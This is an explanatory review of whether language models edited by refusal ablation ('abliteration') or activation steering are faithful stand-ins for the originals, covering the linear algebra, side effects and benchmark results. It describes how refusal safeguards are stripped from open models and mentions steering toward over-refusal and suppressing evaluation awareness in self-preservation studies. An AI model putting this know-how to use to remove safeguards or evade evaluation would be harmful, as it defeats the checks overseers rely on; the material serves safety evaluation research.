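# Are models with edited representations faithful stand-ins for the originals?

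## What an edited model is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Anyone with a copy of the network can change the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers often do this to switch off a trained behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, or to find out what causes it. They then treat the edited network as the original with one thing changed, and report their results as facts about the original. This is justified only if the edit changed nothing else relevant to the question they are studying.

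If a tester wants to know how much a newly published model could tell someone about dangerous biology, a refusal gives almost no information. So the tester alters the model to stop it refusing, asks again and scores the answers. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software for such tests and a trial of it on Llama-3 models with up to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers measured the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and multiplied it by how often the models complied with open-ended versions of the dangerous questions. The original models tended to refuse, the altered ones mostly complied, and the product grew with model size. The natural reading is that the original models already contained the knowledge.

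That reading is plausible, but the tester has examined the edited model rather than the original. An edited model is a faithful proxy if, apart from the intended change, it matches the original on the property being studied. Much of the difficulty is in establishing that match for the answers of most interest, which can't be checked against the original because only the edited model gives them.

### Activations, directions and the two kinds of edit

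Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a step that works on each token separately. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers inside the network at any stage are its activations.

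A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted combination of the numbers. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions. On this view, an activation that extends far along the direction for "French" comes from text in which French matters a good deal. To look for such a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues averaged each model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages.

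Directional ablation removes the component of the activations along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. When Arditi and colleagues applied it to the refusal direction in 13 open chat models, an edit popularly called abliteration, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Activation steering instead adds a multiple of a chosen vector while the model runs. With the refusal vector added, one of the models declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Together, these results support the claim that this direction governs refusal, since a direction that merely accompanied refusal would not be expected to both reduce it when removed and cause it when added.

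Researchers can ablate a direction while the model runs, or they can rewrite the weights so that no part of the network writes along it. Arditi and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, and "edited model" covers both. Unlike ablation, steering has an adjustable strength. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which covers six open models, scales the added vector to the typical size of the model's activations and then multiplies it by a chosen strength. Each strength produces a different steered model, so a result at one strength may not hold at another.

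### What researchers use edited models for

The opening case is the most common use of an edited model, which is to measure a capability that refusals hide. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that this is useful because tests of an open model's released version miss what a determined attacker could turn it into. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse from CTC at West Point, reports a trial of 27 models, including two versions without their safety training and their standard counterparts. The versions without safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of the harmful requests. The article also warns that models without guardrails can behave quite differently from the originals. These figures are best read as a worst case for a published model, and they are little evidence of how the model its developer released is inclined to behave.

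Researchers also use edited models to estimate how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make test results look better than ordinary conduct. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the direction for this awareness in a 49-billion-parameter model, which hardly changed the model's self-preservation score. Steering towards awareness cut the score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. The paper took the steady score under suppression as a sign that awareness had not skewed its measurements. This inference assumes that suppression removed the model's awareness of being tested and left everything else unchanged.

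Studies of mechanism edit a model's internal representations to test what causes its behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examines what drives evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model. Steering the model with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. An edit can also break the model, and the paper reports no results for settings in which the steered model wrote invalid code in more than a tenth of cases.

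### Capability, knowledge and disposition

"Faithful" means different things across these uses because the property under study may be a model's capability, knowledge or disposition. Capability is what the model can do. Knowledge is the information it holds, whether or not its answers express it. Disposition is what it tends to say or do.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the most careful account of the first. On their analysis, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tries". It counts as trying if aiming at the task best explains its output. To pass their test, the output should change when the relevant part of the question changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets 23 + 34 right but fails the test, because it would also answer 57 to 24 +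 34. The account separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts both the definition and the distinction. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly leaves competence intact and makes the model try less often. If they are right, removing refusals has a clear rationale, because it gets the model to try again.

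A disposition affects test results differently from an ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard formula for ability, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Under this formula, more ability always helps. For a disposition, which it calls a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when θ, now the level of the propensity, lies inside a band. In the paper's example, a model that likes red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can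 have a much stronger preference and still choose well. An edit could therefore shift a disposition considerably without changing the results of a test whose items have wide bands.

An edit can change one of the three without changing the others, as an invented case shows. An accounting assistant adds up invoices correctly, gives the right tax rate for books when asked, and, when clients state the wrong rate, corrects them in 90 cases out of 100. After an edit, it adds just as well and still gives the right rate when asked, but it corrects clients in only 40 cases out of 100. The edited assistant is an excellent proxy for the original's capability and knowledge, but a firm that used it to estimate how many of these errors the original lets through would expect 60 in every 100, when the true figure is 10. A different edit could make the assistant less accurate on a few rarely used tax rules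 without changing how it deals with clients.

### What each kind of claim requires

To show that the original model can do a task, the edited model must succeed reliably, by doing the task rather than through some accident of the test, and the edit must not have supplied the ability. Deleting a direction doesn't add knowledge of a subject such as biology, so success after ablation is good evidence that the original had the competence. Success after steering is weaker evidence, because the added vector could in principle carry a hint towards the answer. With either edit, failure is much weaker evidence that the original lacks the ability, because the edit may have damaged it, so an edited model's score is more useful as a lower bound on the original's ability than as an upper bound.

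Harding and Sharadin themselves raise one awkward case. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try, we would want to say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Getting answers from an edited version would not settle whether the original still had the ability. The question hardly matters to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, since others can make the same edit.

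The claim that *the original tends to do it* needs more support than success on a few tasks. The edited model has to do it at the same rate as the original across a range of situations like those the claim is about. Removing refusal changes one disposition and may change related ones too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) looked for such changes on a decision task in which the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference had to be a side effect. After refusal removal, a Gemma model expressed less confidence and a Qwen model more. Someone who knew only the edited versions would have underestimated the original Gemma model's confidence and overestimated the Qwen model's. The check is harder for evaluation awareness, because the tester wants to know how the original behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the original is suspicious throughout the test, there is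 no such behaviour to compare with the edited model's.

A matching output does not establish that the original works the same way, because the edited model may reach that output by another route. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Its example is a state that is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Calling that state the model's decision to soften bad news is a further claim, which takes an intervention to test. But interventions often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, a problem that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Some of these departures are harmless because they have no effect on later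 layers, but others activate parts of the network that are inactive in normal use.

Grant and colleagues demonstrate the harmful kind in a toy network with three hidden units, which sorts inputs into class A if the units' total is positive and class B if it is zero. They take the average difference between the classes and add it to the class B inputs, much as one adds a steering vector. Both inputs flip to A, as intended. For one of them, however, the positive total comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input of either class. An experimenter watching only the output would conclude that the added vector had revealed how the network recognises A, when it had in part activated a pathway the network never uses on natural inputs. A claim about mechanism therefore also needs evidence of which pathway produced the output. In a variant of the same network, they show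 that such an edit can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. No one can test every context, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and trying it in varied settings.

### How researchers measure the difference

The simplest measure is a benchmark difference, the edited model's score on a standard set of questions minus the original's. This difference can be given in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two are easy to confuse. A fall from 50 to 45 percent is a loss of five percentage points, or 10 percent of the original score. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports relative losses of typically 5 to 30 percent on harmless reasoning tasks after refusal removal. Flaws in the questions also affect the difference. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. *What Abliteration Actually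 Costs and Why KL Won't Tell You* cites a finding that simple tricks reach two-thirds accuracy on its multiple-choice form without using the question. A drop on such a test may reflect how the model handles the format.

KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities, so it can detect changes too small to alter an answer. It is the sum, over every possible next token, of the edited model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the original's. Identical models score zero. If the original gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each and the edited model gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) computes it at the first token of each reply and averages over prompts. The paper treats accuracy as a coarse measure that can miss damage until the model is close to collapse. A first-token measurement can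 also miss changes, since two replies can both begin with "The" and then differ.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers train it on labeled examples, such as test prompts and ordinary conversation, and then apply it to new text. Probes are useful when a model's answers may disagree with its internal information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

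Researchers can tell a specific effect from general disturbance by adding a random or unrelated vector, called a control vector, in place of the steering vector. If a random vector of the same size changes behaviour just as much, the effect isn't specific to the steering vector's direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies the same logic to positions in the text. Interventions at one token and at its neighbour moved the activations of a Gemma 3 model about equally far from normal, but had markedly different effects on the confidence it stated. General disturbance alone would have produced similar effects at both.

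### Edited models and helpful-only models

Further training a model to comply with every request can also make it answer everything, and the result is called a helpful-only model. Dombrowski and colleagues include both editing and training in their toolkit and call the products of both "helpful-only", but the two methods can change a model in different ways. Training examples can teach it a tone, a set of attitudes or new information along with compliance. In its worst-case study, OpenAI went further and trained its model to maximise dangerous capability, so the results concern what an attacker could build as well as the capabilities the released model already had.

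Harding and Sharadin count a model after further training as a new model, but they allow that it gives indirect evidence about the old one if the training was light. A skill that takes very little computing power to bring out was probably there before. Ablation gives the model no examples to learn from, so it is better suited to showing that the original model had a skill. That doesn't mean ablation has fewer side effects on the model's dispositions. Nor is a side effect found in a helpful-only model evidence, without a separate test, that an edited model shares it.

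## What the mathematics of removing a direction guarantees

Directional ablation is simple linear algebra, so a researcher can work out some of its effects exactly before running the edited model. These exact results describe the activations immediately after the edit. The algebra guarantees much less about how the rest of the network processes those activations.

### What a single projection does

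Write r = μ − ν for the difference that Arditi and colleagues compute between the average activations on harmful instructions (μ) and harmless ones (ν). Its length is the distance between the two averages, but ablation uses only its direction. Dividing r by its own length gives a vector r̂ of length one, and the edit replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

The term r̂ᵀx is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x. Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of several thousand, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (3, 1, 2). Then r̂ᵀx = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and x′ = (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The component of x′ along r̂ is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0.

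Other parts of the network read the same activation. A linear readout is any weighted sum uᵀx of its numbers. A linear probe computes one, and so does an ordinary neuron before it applies its nonlinear function. Multiplying the ablation formula by uᵀ gives

uᵀx′ = uᵀx − (r̂ᵀx)(uᵀr̂).

The readout therefore changes by −(r̂ᵀx)(uᵀr̂), where r̂ᵀx is the amount of r̂ in the activation and uᵀr̂ is the overlap between u and r̂. Suppose the readout with u = (0.5, 0, 0.866) tracks how certain the model is. Before the edit, it is 1.5 + 1.732, or about 3.23. Its overlap with r̂ is 0.3, so it falls by 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78, to about 2.45. An experimenter who meant to remove only refusal would also have removed about a quarter of the certainty signal.

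Only readouts orthogonal to r̂, those with uᵀr̂ = 0, avoid this immediate change. Many others may be nearly orthogonal, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude. But a model's directions are not random, and those for related concepts can overlap considerably. A small overlap also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, because cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly.

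Even a readout with no overlap is guaranteed to stay the same only until the next nonlinear step. Many transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or token-by-token step. A simple version is to divide the vector by its length. The readout (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to r̂ and equals 2 both before and after the ablation above. But the ablation shortens the vector from 3.74 to 2.69, so after rescaling, the readout is 0.53 in the original and 0.74 in the edited version. The effect is smaller when r̂ makes up less of the vector, as it does on most harmless inputs, but it affects every readout.

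Ablation guarantees that the two groups of prompts have the same average, because the difference between their averages was r and the edit deletes everything along r. A linear probe trained on two groups with the same average can do no better than a constant guess. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) cites an earlier proof that ablation removes all linearly accessible information about the concept in this sense. The guarantee holds for the prompts used to compute the averages, at the point in the network where the researchers took them. The groups may differ along other directions elsewhere in the network, and a nonlinear computation can separate groups that share an average but differ in spread. So an edited model that no longer refuses may still represent the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

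### The same edit made in the weights

A component that writes to the residual stream multiplies its input t by a matrix W and adds the result, which takes the stream from x to x + Wt. Ablating the sum gives

x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t.

If the edit has already removed r̂ from everything written earlier, then r̂ᵀx is zero and the expression reduces to x + W′t, where W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. A model that stores W′ in place of W therefore computes the same activations as one that subtracts the r̂ component at run time. Arditi and colleagues use this argument to show that the two forms are equivalent, so evidence about the side effects of one also applies to the other.

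The argument assumes that the output of W goes straight into the residual stream, which isn't true of every architecture. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists how four model families write to the stream. In Gemma 2, each entry of the matrix's output is rescaled by a learned factor first, which can bring back a component that the weight change removed. For example, the vector (0.8, −0.6, 0) is orthogonal to the r̂ of the example above, but doubling its first entry gives (1.6, −0.6, 0), whose component along r̂ is 0.48. For such a model, a weight edit that ignores the rescaling and a run-time ablation produce different models, so results for one may not hold for the other.

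### Why zero is not a neutral value

Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero on every input, harmful or harmless. This leaves activations on harmless inputs nearly unchanged only if their component along r̂ was already near zero. The difference-in-means method doesn't ensure this, because it uses only the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, not their distance from zero.

Suppose that harmless prompts average 5 along r̂ and harmful ones 9. Ablation moves the harmful prompts by 9 and the harmless ones by 5, and both end up at 0, where neither group normally lies. Subtracting the difference of 4 would take the harmful prompts to 5, where the harmless ones used to be, but would push the harmless ones down to 1. Marshall and colleagues argue that earlier work had treated the zero vector as a natural default without justification, since typical activations are often far from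 zero and the typical level of a behaviour is seldom "none". They propose measuring refusal from a reference point instead. A function with such a constant offset is called affine, hence the title of their paper. The corrected removal is

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀν),

which sets the component to the harmless average, 5 in the example. The average harmless prompt then stays where it was. Individual harmless prompts still move, because one that started at 4 and another that started at 6 both end at 5, and whatever that variation told later layers is lost.

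Marshall and colleagues tried the affine method on ten open models. The most striking case is Hermes Eagle, from the RWKV v5 family of recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Plain ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments, but it wrote coherent text once they restored the offset. They inspected its activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

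The collapse is a single case in an unusual architecture, and the 13 transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested stayed coherent under plain ablation. Ablation seems to displace harmless inputs only modestly in those models. In Gemma 7B, Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the full difference vector pushed harmless activations far from their usual place, while ablation did not. Both edits suppress refusal, but the ablated model was much better at predicting the original's own replies to harmless instructions. Its prediction error was 0.228, compared with 0.656 after subtraction and 0.201 for the original.

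### Refusal has more than one direction

The ablation formula removes one direction, but this changes "one thing" only if refusal is one thing inside the model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* by searching for other directions that reduce refusal when removed and cause it when added. They found cones of such directions, where a cone is the set of directions obtained by mixing a few basic directions in any non-negative proportions. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added.

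A threshold would explain how removing any one of many directions could stop a refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two orthogonal signals exceeds 5, and a typical harmful request produces 3 of each. Deleting either signal leaves 3, so the model complies. It would still refuse a request that produced 6 of each, because the remaining signal alone exceeds 5. An edit to such a model could therefore stop nearly all refusals in a test while leaving one of the two signals that cause them in place.

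Refusal directions can affect each other even when they are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, so ablating either has no immediate effect on the other. Yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. The projection formula guarantees independence only at the point of the edit, and the nonlinear steps that followed did not preserve it. The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction leaves the other equally strong at every layer examined. They found several directions that met this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did. Removing more of them together reduced refusal further, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

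An optimiser can find directions that work even if the model doesn't use them. The researchers partly addressed this problem by showing that changes to a prompt's text can suppress one of the independent directions, so ordinary input can at least affect it. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

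*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares different reasons for refusing. It computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets called for a refusal on safety grounds, while others contained prompts that were too incomplete to answer, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as if it had a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. After the safety direction was ablated, safety refusals collapsed and the model almost stopped refusing harmless requests by mistake, but it still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the time on prompts with non-safety reasons for declining.

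However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, alongside more specialised ones. This would account for Arditi and colleagues' result even if refusal is not a single mechanism, because any of these directions would act on the shared core.

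A one-direction edit can leave some refusals in place, so when an edited model used as a proxy declines a task or asks for missing details, the tester can't conclude that the original lacks the ability. The edit also affects more than safety refusals. If another kind of refusal has a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the ablated one, its readout immediately loses half of the component the edit removed. After such an edit, the accounting assistant from the previous section might become more willing to guess a figure missing from an invoice, although nobody intended that change.

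The difference in means can also include more than refusal, because it captures every average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, including what they are about. Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction is already active on harmful prompts in base models, before any training to refuse. Refusal training seems to have used an existing representation, so deleting the direction need not return the model to its state before that training. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses it. How much of each a given difference-in-means vector contains has to be tested.

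Different edits that remove the same behaviour can also produce different models. Removing either Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised direction or the difference-in-means direction suppresses refusal in Gemma 2 9B, but the first edit lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 4.4 points and the second by 8.3. A finding about "the model without refusal" may therefore apply only to the method used to remove refusal.

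### Activations outside the normal range

A model's activations on real text occupy only a small part of the space available to them. An edit can move them outside that part even when each coordinate has an ordinary value by itself. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both natural points, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks, including adding a mean difference, and all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

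*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, in a transformer built from smooth functions, steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt could produce in the unedited model. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context can receive only finitely many prompts, so the states it can reach without steering are isolated points in a continuous space. The distance between a steered state and a natural one varies smoothly with the weights and isn't zero everywhere, and a function of that kind is zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The result covers steering with a difference-in-means vector. If someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

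The theorem concerns exact matches, so a steered state could differ from a natural one by a billionth and count as unreachable, even if it produced identical text. Mishra and colleagues therefore also searched for matching prompts in three models, and found that the steered activations stayed well away from those of every candidate. They conclude that successfully steering a model is no evidence that a user could get the same behaviour by prompting it. Their proof covers added vectors but not ablation, though it would be surprising if ordinary prompts often produced a component of exactly zero along the removed direction.

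Moving activations outside their normal range can affect what the model writes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the model's natural activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The curved path gave outputs closer to those of the unedited model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes in its theory that capability declines as steering moves activations further from their natural region.

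More troublingly, an edit can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as an added vector did in Grant and colleagues' toy network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already shown how this can happen when a researcher replaces the component of an activation along one direction with its value from another prompt. The illusory direction it describes is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that differs between the prompts but does not affect the output, and one that could affect the output but never varies in practice.

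An example with two-number activations shows the effect. Let prompt A produce (1, 0) and prompt B produce (−1, 0), and let the output depend only on the second number, which is 0 for both. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 mixes the two numbers, so copying A's component along v into B turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output now responds strongly, and v seems to be the direction the network uses to tell A from B, although the output never depended on it on real prompts. Ablation can have the same effect. Removing v from A's activation gives (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second number from 0 to −0.5, a value neither prompt produces.

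Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2-style circuits and when editing facts, where an edit can succeed at a place in the network that doesn't store the fact. They argue that it arises mainly inside the token-by-token steps, where many directions have no effect on the output, and that edits to the residual stream are less prone to it. This is somewhat reassuring for refusal removal, which acts on the residual stream. Wu and colleagues dispute how often the illusion occurs.

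In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) devised a test for such cases with a known answer. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off again to see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. The tasks were simple, such as choosing between "he" and "she" or between "is" and "are".

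On the pronoun task, misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it was larger for a misleading success than for a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Grant and colleagues advise reporting how far an intervention moves the activations, but these results weaken the case for relying on that distance. It is worth knowing, but a small distance doesn't show that the model reached its answer in the normal way.

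Liu and Chen used a better test, based on downstream effects. They forced later neurons back into the range they occupy on natural prompts and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or more when a planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent in one setting, where the search was barred from using the directions that carried the answer. Wrong-route successes therefore look uncommon in ordinary experiments on simple tasks, but become a serious concern when someone optimises an intervention to produce a given result. Nobody has run the same test on refusal removal.

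### How later layers compensate

Deleting part of a network often has less effect than its role would suggest, because later parts compensate for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. An edited model's behaviour therefore reflects both what the edit left intact and how the rest of the network responded to it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup components, which become important only after other components are removed.

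Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is present all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and the researchers varied the signal in those neurons by degrees. They write the setting as a dose λ, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within that range, the contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

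E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is at its midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they opposed the main neurons even in the unedited model, and opposed them less as the signal weakened. One such component in Gemma 2 went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the researchers reduced and then reversed the signal. Someone who only compared the model before and after a deletion would think that a backup had switched on, when a component that had been opposing the main neurons all along was now opposing them less.

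This account also shows why setting a value to zero is a poorly controlled experiment. In the invented example above, harmless prompts sit at 5 and harmful ones at 9, so the midpoint is 7. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a harmful prompt has a dose of +1 at 9, −1 at 5 and −3.5 at zero. Ablation would therefore push the activation far past the value typical of harmless prompts, and the counterweights would respond to that larger change. The straight line doesn't predict the response at that distance, since Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off beyond −1. The actual dose also varies from prompt to prompt, because it depends on the data and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

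The study covers a single task, measured at a single token, and it deals with neurons rather than a refusal direction. It is not known whether refusal has counterweights of this kind. If it does, later layers might restore part of the behaviour after the edit, which would make the direction look less important than it was. Alternatively, the counterweights, with nothing left to oppose, might push the model past the point of merely not refusing.

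### What the theory leaves to measurement

A researcher can easily record r̂ᵀx on ordinary prompts to see how far ablation will move the activations. For any property with a reliable linear probe, the overlap uᵀr̂ gives the immediate change in that property's readout. If both numbers are small, the edit's effect is small, at least initially.

There is no complete list of the readouts a model uses for, say, medical knowledge or candour about its own mistakes, and no practical formula for what dozens of nonlinear layers will do with a displaced activation. Researchers have to measure those effects by running both models on the same material and comparing the results. When the original refuses a request, it gives no answer to compare, so researchers have to infer how faithful the edited model is from how closely the two models agree elsewhere.

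## Benchmark scores before and after refusal removal

Standard benchmarks are useful for comparing an edited model with its original, because the original answers nearly all of the questions and researchers can mark both models on the same items. Most edited models score close to their originals on short-answer tests. Scores drop more on problems that require long reasoning, and a few edits have done serious damage that other common checks missed.

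### Small changes in early chat models

Arditi and colleagues set the baseline for later work by comparing each of their 13 chat models with its edited version on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (school math word problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
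|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 |

In all but two of the 13 models, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, every score on these tests was within the 99 percent confidence interval of the original model's score. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, but that test depends on what a model is inclined to say as well as what it knows.

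A score inside a confidence interval may still reflect a real change, because the interval may be wide. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points for MMLU and 1.3 for GSM8K. A 99 percent interval therefore extends about one point either way on MMLU and more than three on GSM8K, so a real loss of three points in mathematics could go unnoticed in any single model. A loss of that size in all five models would be much harder to miss. Three of the five GSM8K scores in the table rose, and the average change was +0.3 points, so a general three-point loss is unlikely.

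The tests cover only part of what a chat model does. Arditi and colleagues presented the questions without chat formatting, as a public leaderboard did at the time, so the scores were measured slightly outside the setting in which people use the models and the models refuse. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are also usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

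### Occasional large losses

Young's comparison produced a much wider range of results. It covers four publicly available editing tools and 16 chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but Young used the full set of models only to check which tools could process which models. Young measured KL divergence in eight models, all edited with the same tool. Only three models, DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, had benchmark scores both before and after editing. There were three edited versions of each, for a total of nine comparisons.

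The largest gain and the largest loss on GSM8K both came from Yi-1.5-9B. One edit raised its score from 70.89 to 72.40 percent, a gain of 1.51 percentage points, and another lowered it to 52.08 percent, a loss of 18.81 points (26.5 percent in relative terms). The gain is about one standard error and may be chance, but the loss is more than ten times as large. Of the remaining seven changes, six were smaller than one point, and the other was a loss of 4.47 points in DeepSeek-7B.

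Young suggests that the circuits for mathematical reasoning may overlap with those for refusal. If that were the whole explanation, all three edits that removed refusal from Yi-1.5-9B should have damaged its mathematics, but only one did. The comparison is imperfect because Young reported how much refusal remained for only one of the tools, so the edits that left mathematics intact may have removed less refusal. Each result also comes from a single run.

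The KL divergences ranged from 0.043 to 1.646. Young measured them at the first token of replies to harmless prompts and reversed the roles of the two models in the definition given earlier. With the roles reversed, the example in which "yes" and "no" go from 50 percent each to 90 and 10 gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so values from different studies may not be comparable. Within the study, divergence did not track benchmark losses. Yi-1.5-9B lost 18.81 points after an edit with a divergence of 0.248. The same tool produced a higher divergence, 0.317, in Mistral-7B, which lost only 0.15 points, and its lowest, 0.043, in DeepSeek-7B, which lost 4.47. The two models with divergences above 1.6 have no benchmark scores in the comparison, so it doesn't show how a shift that large affects scores.

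A year later, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) covers newer and mostly larger models. Young made 42 edited versions of ten originals, eight of which had between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and two sets of short programming tasks, with any step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Averaged over the five benchmarks, scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. The standard error of a single score was between 0.7 and 3.9 points, so many of the smaller changes could be noise.

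These results are reassuring about recent models too, though not all 42 edits removed refusal thoroughly. Eight of the edited models refused less than 5 percent of harmful prompts, but ten still refused most of them, including one that refused slightly more than its original. A weak edit that preserves capability isn't evidence that a strong one would. Results also varied between runs. When Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random seed, the share of refused prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points.

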